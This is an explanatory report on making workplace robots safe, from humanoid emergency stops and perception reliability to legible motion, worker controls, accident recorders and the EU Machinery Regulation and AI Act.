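Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2:2025 includes force limiting in its binding requirements but puts the limits for the 29 body regions in an informative annex. These limits are therefore guidance, which makes them easier to revise but leaves integrators more room to argue about them.

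### A gentle arm with a blade

A blade makes even a gentle robot arm dangerous because it concentrates the arm's force on a tiny area. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that the permitted force is the permitted pressure multiplied by the contact area. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) gives the pressure limit for the chest as 120 newtons per square centimetre. That would allow 240 newtons (about the weight of a 24-kilogram box) over two square centimetres, although a separate limit on total force may be lower. It would allow only 1.2 newtons (roughly the weight of a small apple) over a hundredth of a square centimetre.

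Even that calculation understates the danger of sharp tools, because pressure limits based on pain from blunter objects don't measure how easily a blade cuts skin. Behrens and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, and cite research that counts a contact area of half a square centimetre as sharp. *GentleHumanoid* calculates that pressing with 15 newtons on a quarter of a square centimetre would stay below the pain limits for the torso and arms. That contact would still be sharp by the definition Behrens and colleagues cite, so staying below the limits wouldn't make it acceptable.

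If a job requires a robot arm to use a blade, the integrator can cover the blade while the arm is moving or keep people at a distance. ANSI, the US standards body, notes that the American version of ISO 10218:2025 replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". This makes it harder to assume that an arm is safe because it is marketed as collaborative.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

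Cutting the power makes most machines safer. An arm with brakes holds its position and a wheeled robot stops, but a two-legged humanoid may collapse. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) warns that locking every joint doesn't necessarily make a humanoid safe either, because it may lock in an unbalanced position and topple.

Machine safety standards generally assume that cutting a machine's power can make it safe, but a humanoid robot needs power to keep its balance. When something fails, its safety therefore depends on software, sensors and motors that may themselves have failed. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

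In a conventional emergency stop, two switches cut the power, and engineers can use data on the parts to calculate how often the whole system is likely to fail. The Siemens system that Ding and colleagues use as a reference is expected to have one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours. Engineers can use the same method for the humanoid's light curtain and safety controller, but not for the software that has to stop the robot while keeping it balanced.

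Stopping faster isn't always safer, because a robot that brakes too hard can lose its balance. If one foot is in the air, it may have to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the G1, and calculated that it could take up to about 1.1 seconds to stop after someone breaks a light beam. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell.

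They also cut the G1's connection to its safety controller twelve times, and each time the robot came to a stable stop. This is encouraging, but a robot that fails one time in five could still succeed twelve times in a row. The G1 is also much smaller than Digit 5.

Neither of the usual methods protects people from a falling humanoid. Suppose Digit 5 stops 1.4 metres from a worker, as the formula might require. It is taller than that, so it could still hit her if it fell forward. Force limiting doesn't help either, because restricting the motors doesn't limit the force of a fall.

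### Designs for safer stopping

Engineers can keep a fence or light curtain around a humanoid, as they did with earlier versions of Digit, or put its upper body on a stable wheeled base. If the robot has to walk among people, engineers need a better way to stop it. IEEE suggests classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop or loss of power. Robots at the lowest level lose power and do nothing else. Better ones apply brakes or curl up. More advanced robots sense their surroundings and use reserve power to move to a safe position. At the highest level, the robot always holds itself so that it would fall away from people.

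Digit 5 is a commercial attempt at such a design. It can sit down when someone comes very close, which gives it less height to fall from, but sitting down takes time and working motors.

Researchers are also trying to predict whether a robot can still stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a system that uses a neural network to check this continuously and triggers a stop while the robot can still do so safely. The researchers tested it on a G1 humanoid robot.

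*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds that forcing a robot to stay upright, for example during a fast run, can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. In simulation, its method stopped a G1 successfully from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500. The states came from recorded movements unlike those used in training. A warehouse robot that walks slowly should do better, but that would need to be shown on a real robot. A controlled fall also needs clear floor space, which may be hard to find in a busy aisle.

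### The unfinished standard for humanoids

No international standard yet specifies how a balancing robot should stop safely in a workplace. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around. According to a proposal published by the British trade association MTA in 2025, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

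The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 said in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028. Employers may be using Digit 5 before the standard is published.

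Even after publication, Part 1 will cover only the robot, and a separate Part 2 will cover how integrators build it into a workplace. Part 1 also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control. This would leave out a humanoid that someone steers remotely, although it could fall on a worker as easily as an autonomous one.

The committee also has to decide how specific to make the standard. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That allows for better designs later, but someone then needs a convincing way to test whether a robot achieves those outcomes.

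### Can learned perception protect people?

A wheeled robot can stop for anything in its way, but a humanoid can't, because its job is to touch things, as an engineer quoted by Tech Briefs points out. It has to get close to boxes but not to people, so it needs to tell them apart, which usually requires software trained on examples.

Learned perception can also make robots more productive. Companies often keep a robot slow enough to be safe in the most dangerous situation that could arise. The system in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses deep learning to locate people, so the robot can speed up when they are far enough away. But if the software misses someone, the robot may speed up while that person is too close.

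It is hard to prove that such software is reliable enough. IEEE says that the most important safety functions of industrial robots typically have to meet PL d, a reliability level of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is about 45 times the total hours Agility's fleet has worked so far.

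Engineers usually calculate a switch's failure rate from data on its parts instead of running a long test, then add a second switch in case the first one breaks. This works well for parts that fail at random. But a neural network can miss a crouching worker even when every part is working, and it will probably miss her again in the same position and light. A second copy of the network would make the same mistake. A different kind of sensor would help more, provided it doesn't have the same blind spots.

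The car industry uses a standard, ISO 21448, to identify dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. In the Uber crash, for example, the software failed to recognise a pedestrian whom the radar had detected. IEEE recommends a similar approach for humanoids.

For now, a company can use learned perception as an extra safeguard without relying on it. Ding and colleagues gave their G1 a laser sensor that stops it near obstacles. Nobody had established how reliable this function was, so they left it out of their safety calculations, and the light curtain still had to protect people without it.

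Agility can't do the same if it wants Digit 5 to walk down aisles without barriers. Its chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told TecnoAndroid only that the robot uses several kinds of vision-based sensors, and that its onboard computer is part of a safety case the company is still building. A separate safety controller helps if the main software crashes, but it can't respond to a person no sensor detects. Whoever certifies the robot should test it with people who are crouching, carrying large boxes or partly hidden behind a pallet, as warehouse workers often are.

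## How can workers know what a robot will do, change it, and find out later why it acted?

A robot can show where it is going by the way it moves or with a signal such as a spoken warning. In experiments, both help people predict what it will do, but few took place in real workplaces. How much workers can change what the robot does depends on the employer's rules as well as the robot's controls. After an accident, a recorder in the robot can help investigators find the cause, but it may also collect a lot of information about the people nearby.

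### Movements that reveal a goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable movement from legible movement. A robot's movement is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect. For example, if a robot reaches for the right-hand cup of two that are close together, a worker who knows which cup it will take probably expects its hand to go straight there. The movement is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

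Making a robot's movement predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early. A straight reach for the right cup is predictable, but at first it looks almost the same as a straight reach for the left one. If the robot's hand swings out to the right before moving forward, the worker can tell the goal much sooner, although the path is longer than she would have expected.

The mathematical model assumes that people expect robots to be efficient. As the hand moves, the observer compares how well the path so far fits each goal. If both cups are equally far from the starting point and she has no other reason to favour either, the probability she gives to the right cup is:

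P(right) = e^(−R) / (e^(−R) + e^(−L))

R and L are the costs of finishing the movement at the right and left cups from the hand's current position. Suppose the cups are 50 centimetres in front of the hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and one 10 centimetres to the right, and every two centimetres of remaining distance add one unit of cost. After the hand has moved 10 centimetres forward on the straight path to the right cup, it is 40.8 centimetres from that cup and 41.8 from the left one, so the worker gives the right cup a probability of about 62 per cent. If the hand has instead swung out directly in line with the right cup, the distances are 40.0 and 44.7 centimetres, and the probability is about 91 per cent. The detour adds only about three centimetres to the whole path.

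To plan a legible movement, software searches for the path with the highest score over its whole duration. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the score as:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

This is the weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement. The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments because any path reveals its goal by the end.

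The formula doesn't limit how much a robot can exaggerate its path, but exaggeration only helps people up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, showed 297 people online a dot moving towards one of two goals. More exaggerated paths were easier to read at first, but eventually further exaggeration didn't help. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident halfway through than those who saw a moderate one, and were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

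The same paper found that legible paths helped people guess the goal sooner, but the effect was small. One difficulty is that people disagree about what a robot will naturally do. When the researchers asked five people how a two-armed robot would reach for an object, each expected a different path. One person thought the robot would go round the side because its hand was big enough to knock over a second object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time.

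### Does legible motion help people work?

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested legible motion with 18 people and a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup for each tea order, and the participant collected ingredients to match the colour. When two cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33 per cent faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. But they didn't finish the task significantly faster, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference.

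A third kind of motion, which avoided obstacles but took no account of the person watching, was much worse than the other two. This result matters more in practice than the advantage of legible over predictable motion, because an employer can often get most of the benefit by making a robot move smoothly and directly.

Legible motion didn't make these participants feel safer than predictable motion did. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion improved people's sense of safety, comfort and trust. It also notes that researchers know little about how legible motion affects the corrections people give a robot, which matters if a worker has to redirect it.

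People find it harder to tell which object a robot is reaching for when the objects are cluttered. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, asked 40 people to guess which object a real robot arm was reaching for, and tested two methods for planning legible motion. With both methods, guesses were significantly further from the right object when there were 20 cluttered objects than when there were five in a row. The method designed for clutter did better than the older one, but people were still unsure during the first part of the movement. Many participants found sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother movements. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues suggest that someone trained to work with a robot may benefit most from consistency, which would favour predictable motion for a packer who sees the same robot every day.

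Developers can also train a policy that moves the robot legibly. One such system, Legibility Diffuser, ignores how ambiguous the scene is and needs someone to set the strength of the effect by hand, according to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026). The robot might therefore exaggerate a movement that was already clear.

When a robot is uncertain, a simple response is probably better than a clever detour. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that a robot should move more predictably as its uncertainty rises, and should yield or ask for clarification if movement alone can't make its intention clear. This seems sensible for a narrow aisle, where a robot that waits is easy to understand.

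### Lights, voices and arrows

A robot can also announce what it will do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 online participants short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them to choose its next action from six options. With no signal, they were right about 14 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Body movements such as leaning into a turn raised this to 44 per cent, lights to 58 per cent, spoken phrases to 82 per cent and written ones to 88 per cent. Adding a second signal to lights, speech or text didn't improve accuracy.

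The phrase "turning left" gave people the answer, so it isn't surprising that they did well after reading it. The videos also enlarged the robot's display. In a warehouse, a packer may be behind the robot, speak another language or hear four other robots talking at once. People given no signal rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7, although they were mostly wrong, and this may be the more useful finding. The robot's body movements tripled accuracy but slightly lowered confidence. An employer who asks workers whether they feel able to predict a robot could therefore get a misleading answer.

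A robot's signal lights can be useless to people who haven't learned what they mean. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test at the University of Texas at Austin in which a robot and a person approached each other in a hallway less than two metres wide. The robot blinked a turn signal before changing lanes, but participants didn't understand it, so it didn't help them avoid conflicts. People did understand the signal if they had first seen the robot use it while making an ordinary turn. Employers can easily give new staff this demonstration, but a delivery driver who visits once a month may miss it.

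The same laboratory then tried a virtual head on a screen that turned towards the lane the robot was about to enter. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) found in *Unclogging Our Arteries* that people interpreted the head more easily than the light. In an earlier part of the study, two of the researchers walked towards strangers in a busy corridor. The researchers collided with or had to dodge 49 per cent of the strangers when looking away from the direction they were about to take, compared with 30 per cent when looking towards it.

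The direction of a robot's gaze matters. Hart and colleagues cite a virtual-reality experiment in which eye contact from simulated pedestrians did not significantly help participants and pedestrians avoid each other. Yet *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) cites a study in which people felt more comfortable when a robot kept eye contact than when it looked at its destination. Eye contact could therefore make people more comfortable with a robot while giving them less information about where it is going.

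A robot can also project its path. Hart and colleagues describe an experiment in which an arrow on the floor showed people how a robot would pass them in a hallway. *Seeing Thru Walls* argues that projection and augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view, can be clearer than lights or gaze. Augmented reality could also show a packer a robot still hidden behind a stack of pallets. But everyone in the aisle would need a working headset, whereas visitors can see an arrow on the floor without one.

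Most of these studies tested people who encountered a signal only a few times. A packer may encounter the same signal hundreds of times a week, and people learn to ignore warnings that rarely matter. In laboratory studies, people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it proves genuine, a pattern called probability matching. If a robot beeps whenever it moves, workers will probably stop noticing the beep, even when the robot is about to turn towards them. They would have more reason to heed a signal that sounds only before the robot changes direction.

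### When can a worker really intervene?

Knowing where a robot is going is of limited use to someone who can't do anything about it. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The caregivers generally viewed care robots positively but raised concerns about dependability and the need for human oversight. A stop button on the wall may formally meet that need without giving anyone control.

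To intervene, a worker has to reach the control in time and know what the control does. The operator in the invented warehouse accident was next to a button, but the robot covered the last metre before she could have pressed it. Kenji Urada's colleagues had more time, but they didn't know that opening the fence would cut the robot's power. An employer can check for both problems with a drill that asks workers what they expect a control to do, then times them as they use it to stop the robot, starting from where they normally stand.

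A worker also needs permission to intervene and must not be penalised for doing so. Suppose a picker who has to handle 300 items an hour stops a robot for three minutes because it is behaving strangely. If her productivity software counts those minutes as working time, her rate for the hour drops by 5 per cent, and she may hesitate next time. Many of the South Koreans injured by robots had been removing debris or checking products without properly stopping the machine. The records don't show how many were worried about output, but an employer can easily remove that reason for taking the risk by excluding stopped time from productivity figures.

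Employers may fear that workers will stop robots too often. Toyota has long used a compromise on its assembly lines. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't solve it before the vehicle reaches the end of the workstation. This works for a badly fitted door, where a few seconds' delay does no harm, but a robot moving towards someone has to stop at the first pull.

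### Stopping, pausing, redirecting and keeping robots out

A full stop is sometimes a poor choice. A worker who wants to pick up a dropped glove doesn't need to shut down the aisle, and if that is her only option, she may reach in while the robot is moving.

| Action | What the robot does | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts until someone resets it | It has trapped someone, or might move again | A humanoid may fall, or the robot may block a way out |
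| Pause | Halts, but stays ready to continue | Someone needs the space for a moment | It may restart while she is still there |
| Redirect | Takes another route or starts another task | Someone sees trouble well in advance | It may surprise people on the new route |
| No-go area | Stays out until someone lifts the restriction | Someone will be working in one place for a while | Someone may mark the wrong area or lift the restriction too early |

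*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot still affects the space around it after it is turned off. A robot stopped in a narrow aisle may trap a worker just as a moving one would, so someone nearby needs a safe way to push or drive it clear.

Workers also need to know whether a stopped robot can restart by itself. In 2015, a dock coordinator died under a driverless forklift while clearing an obstruction from it. The forklift restarted as soon as its path looked clear. A light showing that it could restart by itself might have warned him, if he had known what the light meant.

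The great advantage of a no-go area is that nobody has to react quickly. In Amazon's warehouses, staff used to mark out where they would be working before they went among the robots, and the route planner kept the robots away. But a worker who goes in to retrieve one fallen item may notice another a few metres beyond the boundary and leave the protected area to get it.

Amazon's robotic tech vest moves the protected area with the worker. Its radio signal makes nearby robots slow down, stop or change their routes. By early 2019, Amazon had introduced the vests at more than 25 sites, counted over a million activations and described the vests as a success. An activation means only that a robot responded to a vest, which may happen many times while a worker walks across the floor, so the count doesn't measure how many injuries the vests prevented. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare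 collisions per hour workers spent among the robots before and after Amazon introduced the vests.

A vest lets its wearer influence the robots, but gives the wearer little choice about how. It does not protect someone who has forgotten to put one on. Employers should therefore treat it as an addition to other protection, and make sure that robots still stop for a person when they receive no signal.

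### When more human input makes things worse

Giving people more ways to override a machine doesn't always make it safer. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their automatic collision-avoidance systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, who didn't know this, told the first crew to descend. Each instruction would have been reasonable alone, but the first crew followed the controller while the second followed its automatic system, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two planes died.

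A warehouse worker could create a similar conflict by redirecting a robot away from herself and towards a colleague. More choice also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people did best with a single option, but only because the software had picked the right one.

Human input is especially dangerous when it restarts a machine. In 2024, a co-worker reset a robot without knowing that an 18-year-old was inside its enclosure. He should not have been able to do so without a clear view of the enclosure. Because a mistaken restart can kill someone and a mistaken stop usually just causes a delay, it makes sense to let anyone stop a robot but allow only a trained person with a clear view to restart it. Stopping a humanoid abruptly can make it fall, so its stop button should trigger the safest available stop and not simply cut the power.

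### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would record a robot's internal states before an accident, so that investigators could find out why the robot made a wrong decision. Winfield and Jirotka proposed that it also record the workings of any software that checks the robot's choices against ethical rules. Few workplace robots have such software, but a recorder would be useful without it.

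*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for a robot data recorder, which can be a separate device or software. The recorder securely stores what the robot sensed, what its motors did and what its control system decided. The draft is for social robots, which are designed to interact with people, but investigators would need the same information from a robot in a warehouse.

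In the invented accident at the blind corner, the recorder's data could show that the remote supervisor had restarted the robot a minute earlier, that it was travelling at 1.5 metres per second, and that its scanner first detected the packer one metre away. The data couldn't show who had stacked pallets at the corner or whether anyone had complained about them. In Capgemini's *The need for responsible autonomous systems*, Jirotka recommends combining the robot's data with other evidence, such as bystanders' recordings and data from nearby sensors.

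RoboTIPS, a research project involving both Winfield and Jirotka, has staged accidents to practise this kind of investigation. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the body. Afterwards, other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared their statements with data from the black box. They had to work out what happened, why, and what changes would prevent a repeat.

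Rehearsals like these can reveal missing data or badly chosen questions before anyone gets hurt, but they don't by themselves show that a black box helps investigators find the right cause more often. RoboTIPS could test this fairly easily, because the organisers of a staged accident know its true cause. They could give the black box data to half of the investigating teams and compare how many teams in each half find the cause.

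A recorder could also capture near misses that workers are afraid to report. If its data show robots braking hard at the same corner five times in a week, the employer can move the pallets there before a robot hits anyone.

### Information for different people

A packer needs an answer about a robot's behavior within seconds, while an investigator can spend days studying its log. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, therefore sets separate levels for users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. The levels run from zero (no transparency) to five.

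For users, level one requires accessible information about how the system behaves, such as a manual with example situations. Level two adds interactive training. At level three, a user can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at level four, they can ask what it would do in a particular situation. At level five, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

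The highest level isn't always best. A picker who works beside a humanoid all day would learn a lot from asking whether it would lift a box while she was crouching underneath, but she would probably start to ignore a continuous commentary. The categories also fit workplaces imperfectly, since a packer with no role in running a robot resembles a bystander but meets it far more often than a member of the public would.

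### Recording workers along with robots

A robot that records its surroundings also records the people in them. Its cameras may show who took a long break, who chatted and who worked slowly after an injury. An employer could justify the recording as a safety measure and later use it for discipline. This would be unfair to workers who had accepted it for safety reasons, and they might avoid the robots or cover the cameras.

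Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under international rules cited in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the sole purpose of an aircraft accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. The rules also restrict the release of cockpit recordings. Older cockpit voice recorders kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, which gave pilots some privacy on uneventful flights.

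A workplace recorder could similarly overwrite its camera images every few minutes and save them only after a collision, a hard stop or a worker's request. But some causes take longer to develop. When the humanoid dropped a box on Tuesday, an important clue was that it had fumbled another on Monday. To preserve such clues, the employer could keep data on the robot's grip, speed and software version for months, while deleting images of people much sooner.

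Investigators of the Uber crash had both video of the operator and the car's data on how its software classified Elaine Herzberg. With only the video, they could easily have blamed the operator alone. A company that films its workers but keeps no record of its robots' decisions makes those workers likely to become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the robots' failures.

Trade secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to learn from the records. A manufacturer may reasonably refuse to publish its grip software, but others can learn a lot from an accident without seeing the code. Jirotka gives the example of a vehicle that misses a stop sign because of a sticker on it. The developer could warn others about the sticker without revealing how the vision system works. Similarly, the humanoid's supplier could warn every customer about boxes wrapped in plastic film. An open format for recorders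 would also let investigators interpret the data without relying on the manufacturer.

### Explanations that miss the cause

Even complete records can lead to the wrong explanation. An engineer might look at the images from just before an accident and conclude that a reflection on the floor caused the robot's error. That may be true, but a learned policy responds to thousands of details at once, and the reflection may just be the one a person notices.

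Software that explains neural networks can make the same kind of mistake. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used methods highlighted much the same areas even after the researchers replaced many of the network's learned values with random ones. These convincing pictures therefore couldn't have been a reliable guide to what the network had learned.

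Witnesses can also see intentions that aren't there. In the tea experiment by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, a planner that relied partly on random sampling produced the movements that took least account of people. Some participants said the robot was searching for a cup or had tricked them. A packer could likewise tell an investigator in good faith that a robot "went for" her when it had no such aim.

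A better test is to replay the accident in a simulator and change one thing at a time. If the robot still turns when the reflection is gone, the reflection wasn't necessary for the accident. The replay requires the exact software version, the original sensor readings, and any random numbers the policy used. Without them, the simulated robot may act differently for reasons unrelated to the accident.

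### Design principles

- Make the robot's goal clear early when several possible goals are close together, but avoid large detours. Experiments support this, though the effects were sometimes small and clutter weakened them.
- Choose signals that people understand without training, and test them on the actual floor. The failed turn signals in Texas are good evidence for the first part. The second rests on argument alone.
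- Warn people when the robot is about to change what it is doing, and keep it quiet otherwise. The evidence comes from alarms in a laboratory, not from robots.
- When the robot is uncertain, make it slow down, wait or ask for help. This rests on argument alone.
- Show whether a stationary robot can restart by itself. The forklift death illustrates the danger, but the remedy rests on argument alone.
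- Let anyone stop a robot, and let only someone who can see the whole danger area restart it. Fatal accidents support the restriction on restarting. Letting anyone stop it rests on argument alone.
- Don't count the time a worker spends stopping a robot against her productivity. This rests on argument alone.
- Keep the robot's own data long enough to investigate, delete images of workers sooner, and don't use either for routine discipline. Aviation offers a precedent, but for robots this rests on argument alone.
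- Test an explanation by replaying the event before acting on it. Research on image-recognition networks shows why a plausible explanation isn't enough, but the use of replay in robot accidents rests on argument alone.

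## What must manufacturers and employers do before a robot starts work?

In the European Union, a manufacturer must assess a robot's risks and declare that it meets legal safety requirements before selling it. The employer must then assess the risks of using it in a particular workplace. In the United States, federal safety law puts nearly all of these duties on the employer, and the regulator, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots.

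### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, most of a manufacturer's duties in the European Union will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive. Dealers can keep selling machines that manufacturers put on the market under the old rules before that date.

A manufacturer has to identify a machine's hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse and, if the machine learns, from the ways it is designed to change in use. The manufacturer must then ensure that the machine meets the requirements in Annex III of the Regulation and sign a declaration that it does. Most machines don't need an outside assessment of this, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), but six categories do. Two of them cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using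 machine learning approaches", so a robot that learns to recognise people as it works would need one.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The humanoid that dropped a box on a picker is a borderline case, because its policy came from machine learning but stays the same between updates. If its person detector worked the same way, the manufacturer could argue that the detector doesn't evolve and avoid an outside assessment. That would be strange, since a fixed neural network is just as hard to interpret as one that keeps learning.

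Some of the requirements are very strict as written. Control systems must be designed so that no piece held by the machine falls, but the humanoid's supplier expected occasional drops. Annex III allows for the possibility that current technology may not be able to meet every objective, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible. To rely on this allowance, the supplier would have to explain why the robot couldn't wait until nobody was under the shelf.

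### Supervising a robot from a distance

Annex III has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, it must have a "supervisory function" that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts her to danger. If this function isn't active, the machine must not be able to run.

The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. She can do so only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine must also perform its own safety functions while following her commands, so that a mistaken restart doesn't send it into someone its sensors can detect.

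In the invented accident at the blind corner, the remote supervisor restarted a robot after seeing an empty aisle on camera. The information she receives must give her "a complete and accurate view" of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area. A camera view blocked by pallets arguably doesn't meet this requirement. If so, an investigator should ask why the system let her restart the robot, as well as why she restarted it.

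The rules don't limit how many robots one person may supervise, but under Annex III designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, the problem Bainbridge described. A manufacturer could try to comply by adding alarms, but someone supervising many robots might then get more alarms than they can deal with.

### Explaining what comes next

The Regulation requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators "in a comprehensible manner", such as "what it is going to do and why". The machine must also respond to people appropriately, for instance through words, gestures or movement.

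A robot can tell people what it will do with a phrase such as "turning left". Telling them why is harder, because if a learned policy chose the turn, there may be no accurate explanation that people near the robot could use. The Regulation also provides no test of what is comprehensible. A manufacturer could use a test from the experiments on robot signals and ask people who have never seen the robot to predict its next move.

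The duty to explain covers only operators. The Regulation defines them broadly enough to include people who clean, repair or move the machine, but not a packer who walks past it. She benefits from a separate requirement to prevent dangerous contact and psychological stress where people and machines share a space. It would have been better to extend the duty to explain to her, because she knows less about the robot than the operator does.

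### What the robot must record

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, Annex III requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for one year after collection. Any machine's control system must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload.

These records exist "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies with Annex III, and the authority must give a reason for requesting them. The Regulation gives injured workers and safety representatives no right to see them. They might get the records through a court under the new product liability rules, but judges will have to decide how such disclosure fits with the word "exclusively".

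One year is also a short time to keep the log. William Holbrook sued in 2017 over an accident in July 2015, and by then a log like this could have been gone. The duty also covers only safety systems, though other parts of a robot can hurt someone. The humanoid's grip policy may count as ordinary handling software, so the Regulation might not require a record of why it held the box so loosely. The robot would still have to collect evidence that someone had modified its software, which could lead an investigator to the Sunday-night update.

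### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI. This includes some AI that protects people from machines, such as software that detects a worker and triggers the brakes. Originally, manufacturers of machines with such AI would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, with effect from 27 July 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but apply to those in Section B, which include aircraft, through the law for that kind of product.

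The European Commission must therefore add the requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by adopting delegated acts, detailed rules that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the following parts of the AI Act:

| Requirement | What it could mean for AI that detects workers |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The developer keeps looking for new ways it could fail |
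| Data governance | The training images include people who are crouching or carrying boxes |
| Documentation and logs | An investigator can find out what the system detected and when |
| Information for users | The instructions explain when it is likely to miss someone |
| Human oversight | A person can understand its limits, notice a malfunction and stop it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | It still works in poor light and resists tampering |
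| Quality management | The developer has a set procedure for testing each update |
| Monitoring after sale | The developer collects evidence of missed detections |
| Reporting of serious incidents | The authorities hear about a serious injury |

The AI Act's rules on human oversight require more than the supervisory function. The system's design must help the person in charge understand what it can and can't do, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automation. A remote supervisor can meet every condition for restarting a robot without knowing the system's limits or being aware of this tendency.

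The list leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers companies that use high-risk AI. These companies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and employers must tell workers before using such a system. These duties would have applied to an employer whose robots had high-risk AI, and the delegated acts don't have to replace them. From 2 December 2027, the duties will still apply to software that monitors workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their behaviour, because the AI Act treats that software as high-risk in its own right.

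### Does the change weaken protection?

The argument for the change is that two laws could require overlapping work on the same safety system. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French body that follows occupational risks, says a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the whole machine. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

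Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, especially for small manufacturers. But industriAll Europe, a federation of unions in manufacturing, mining and energy, asked for evidence that the old arrangement burdened companies disproportionately. The Omnibus says only that the two laws "might lead to overlaps" and gives no estimate of the cost. For products that stay in Section A, it lets the Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where the product's own law protects people at least as well. Lawmakers could have used this milder remedy for machinery too.

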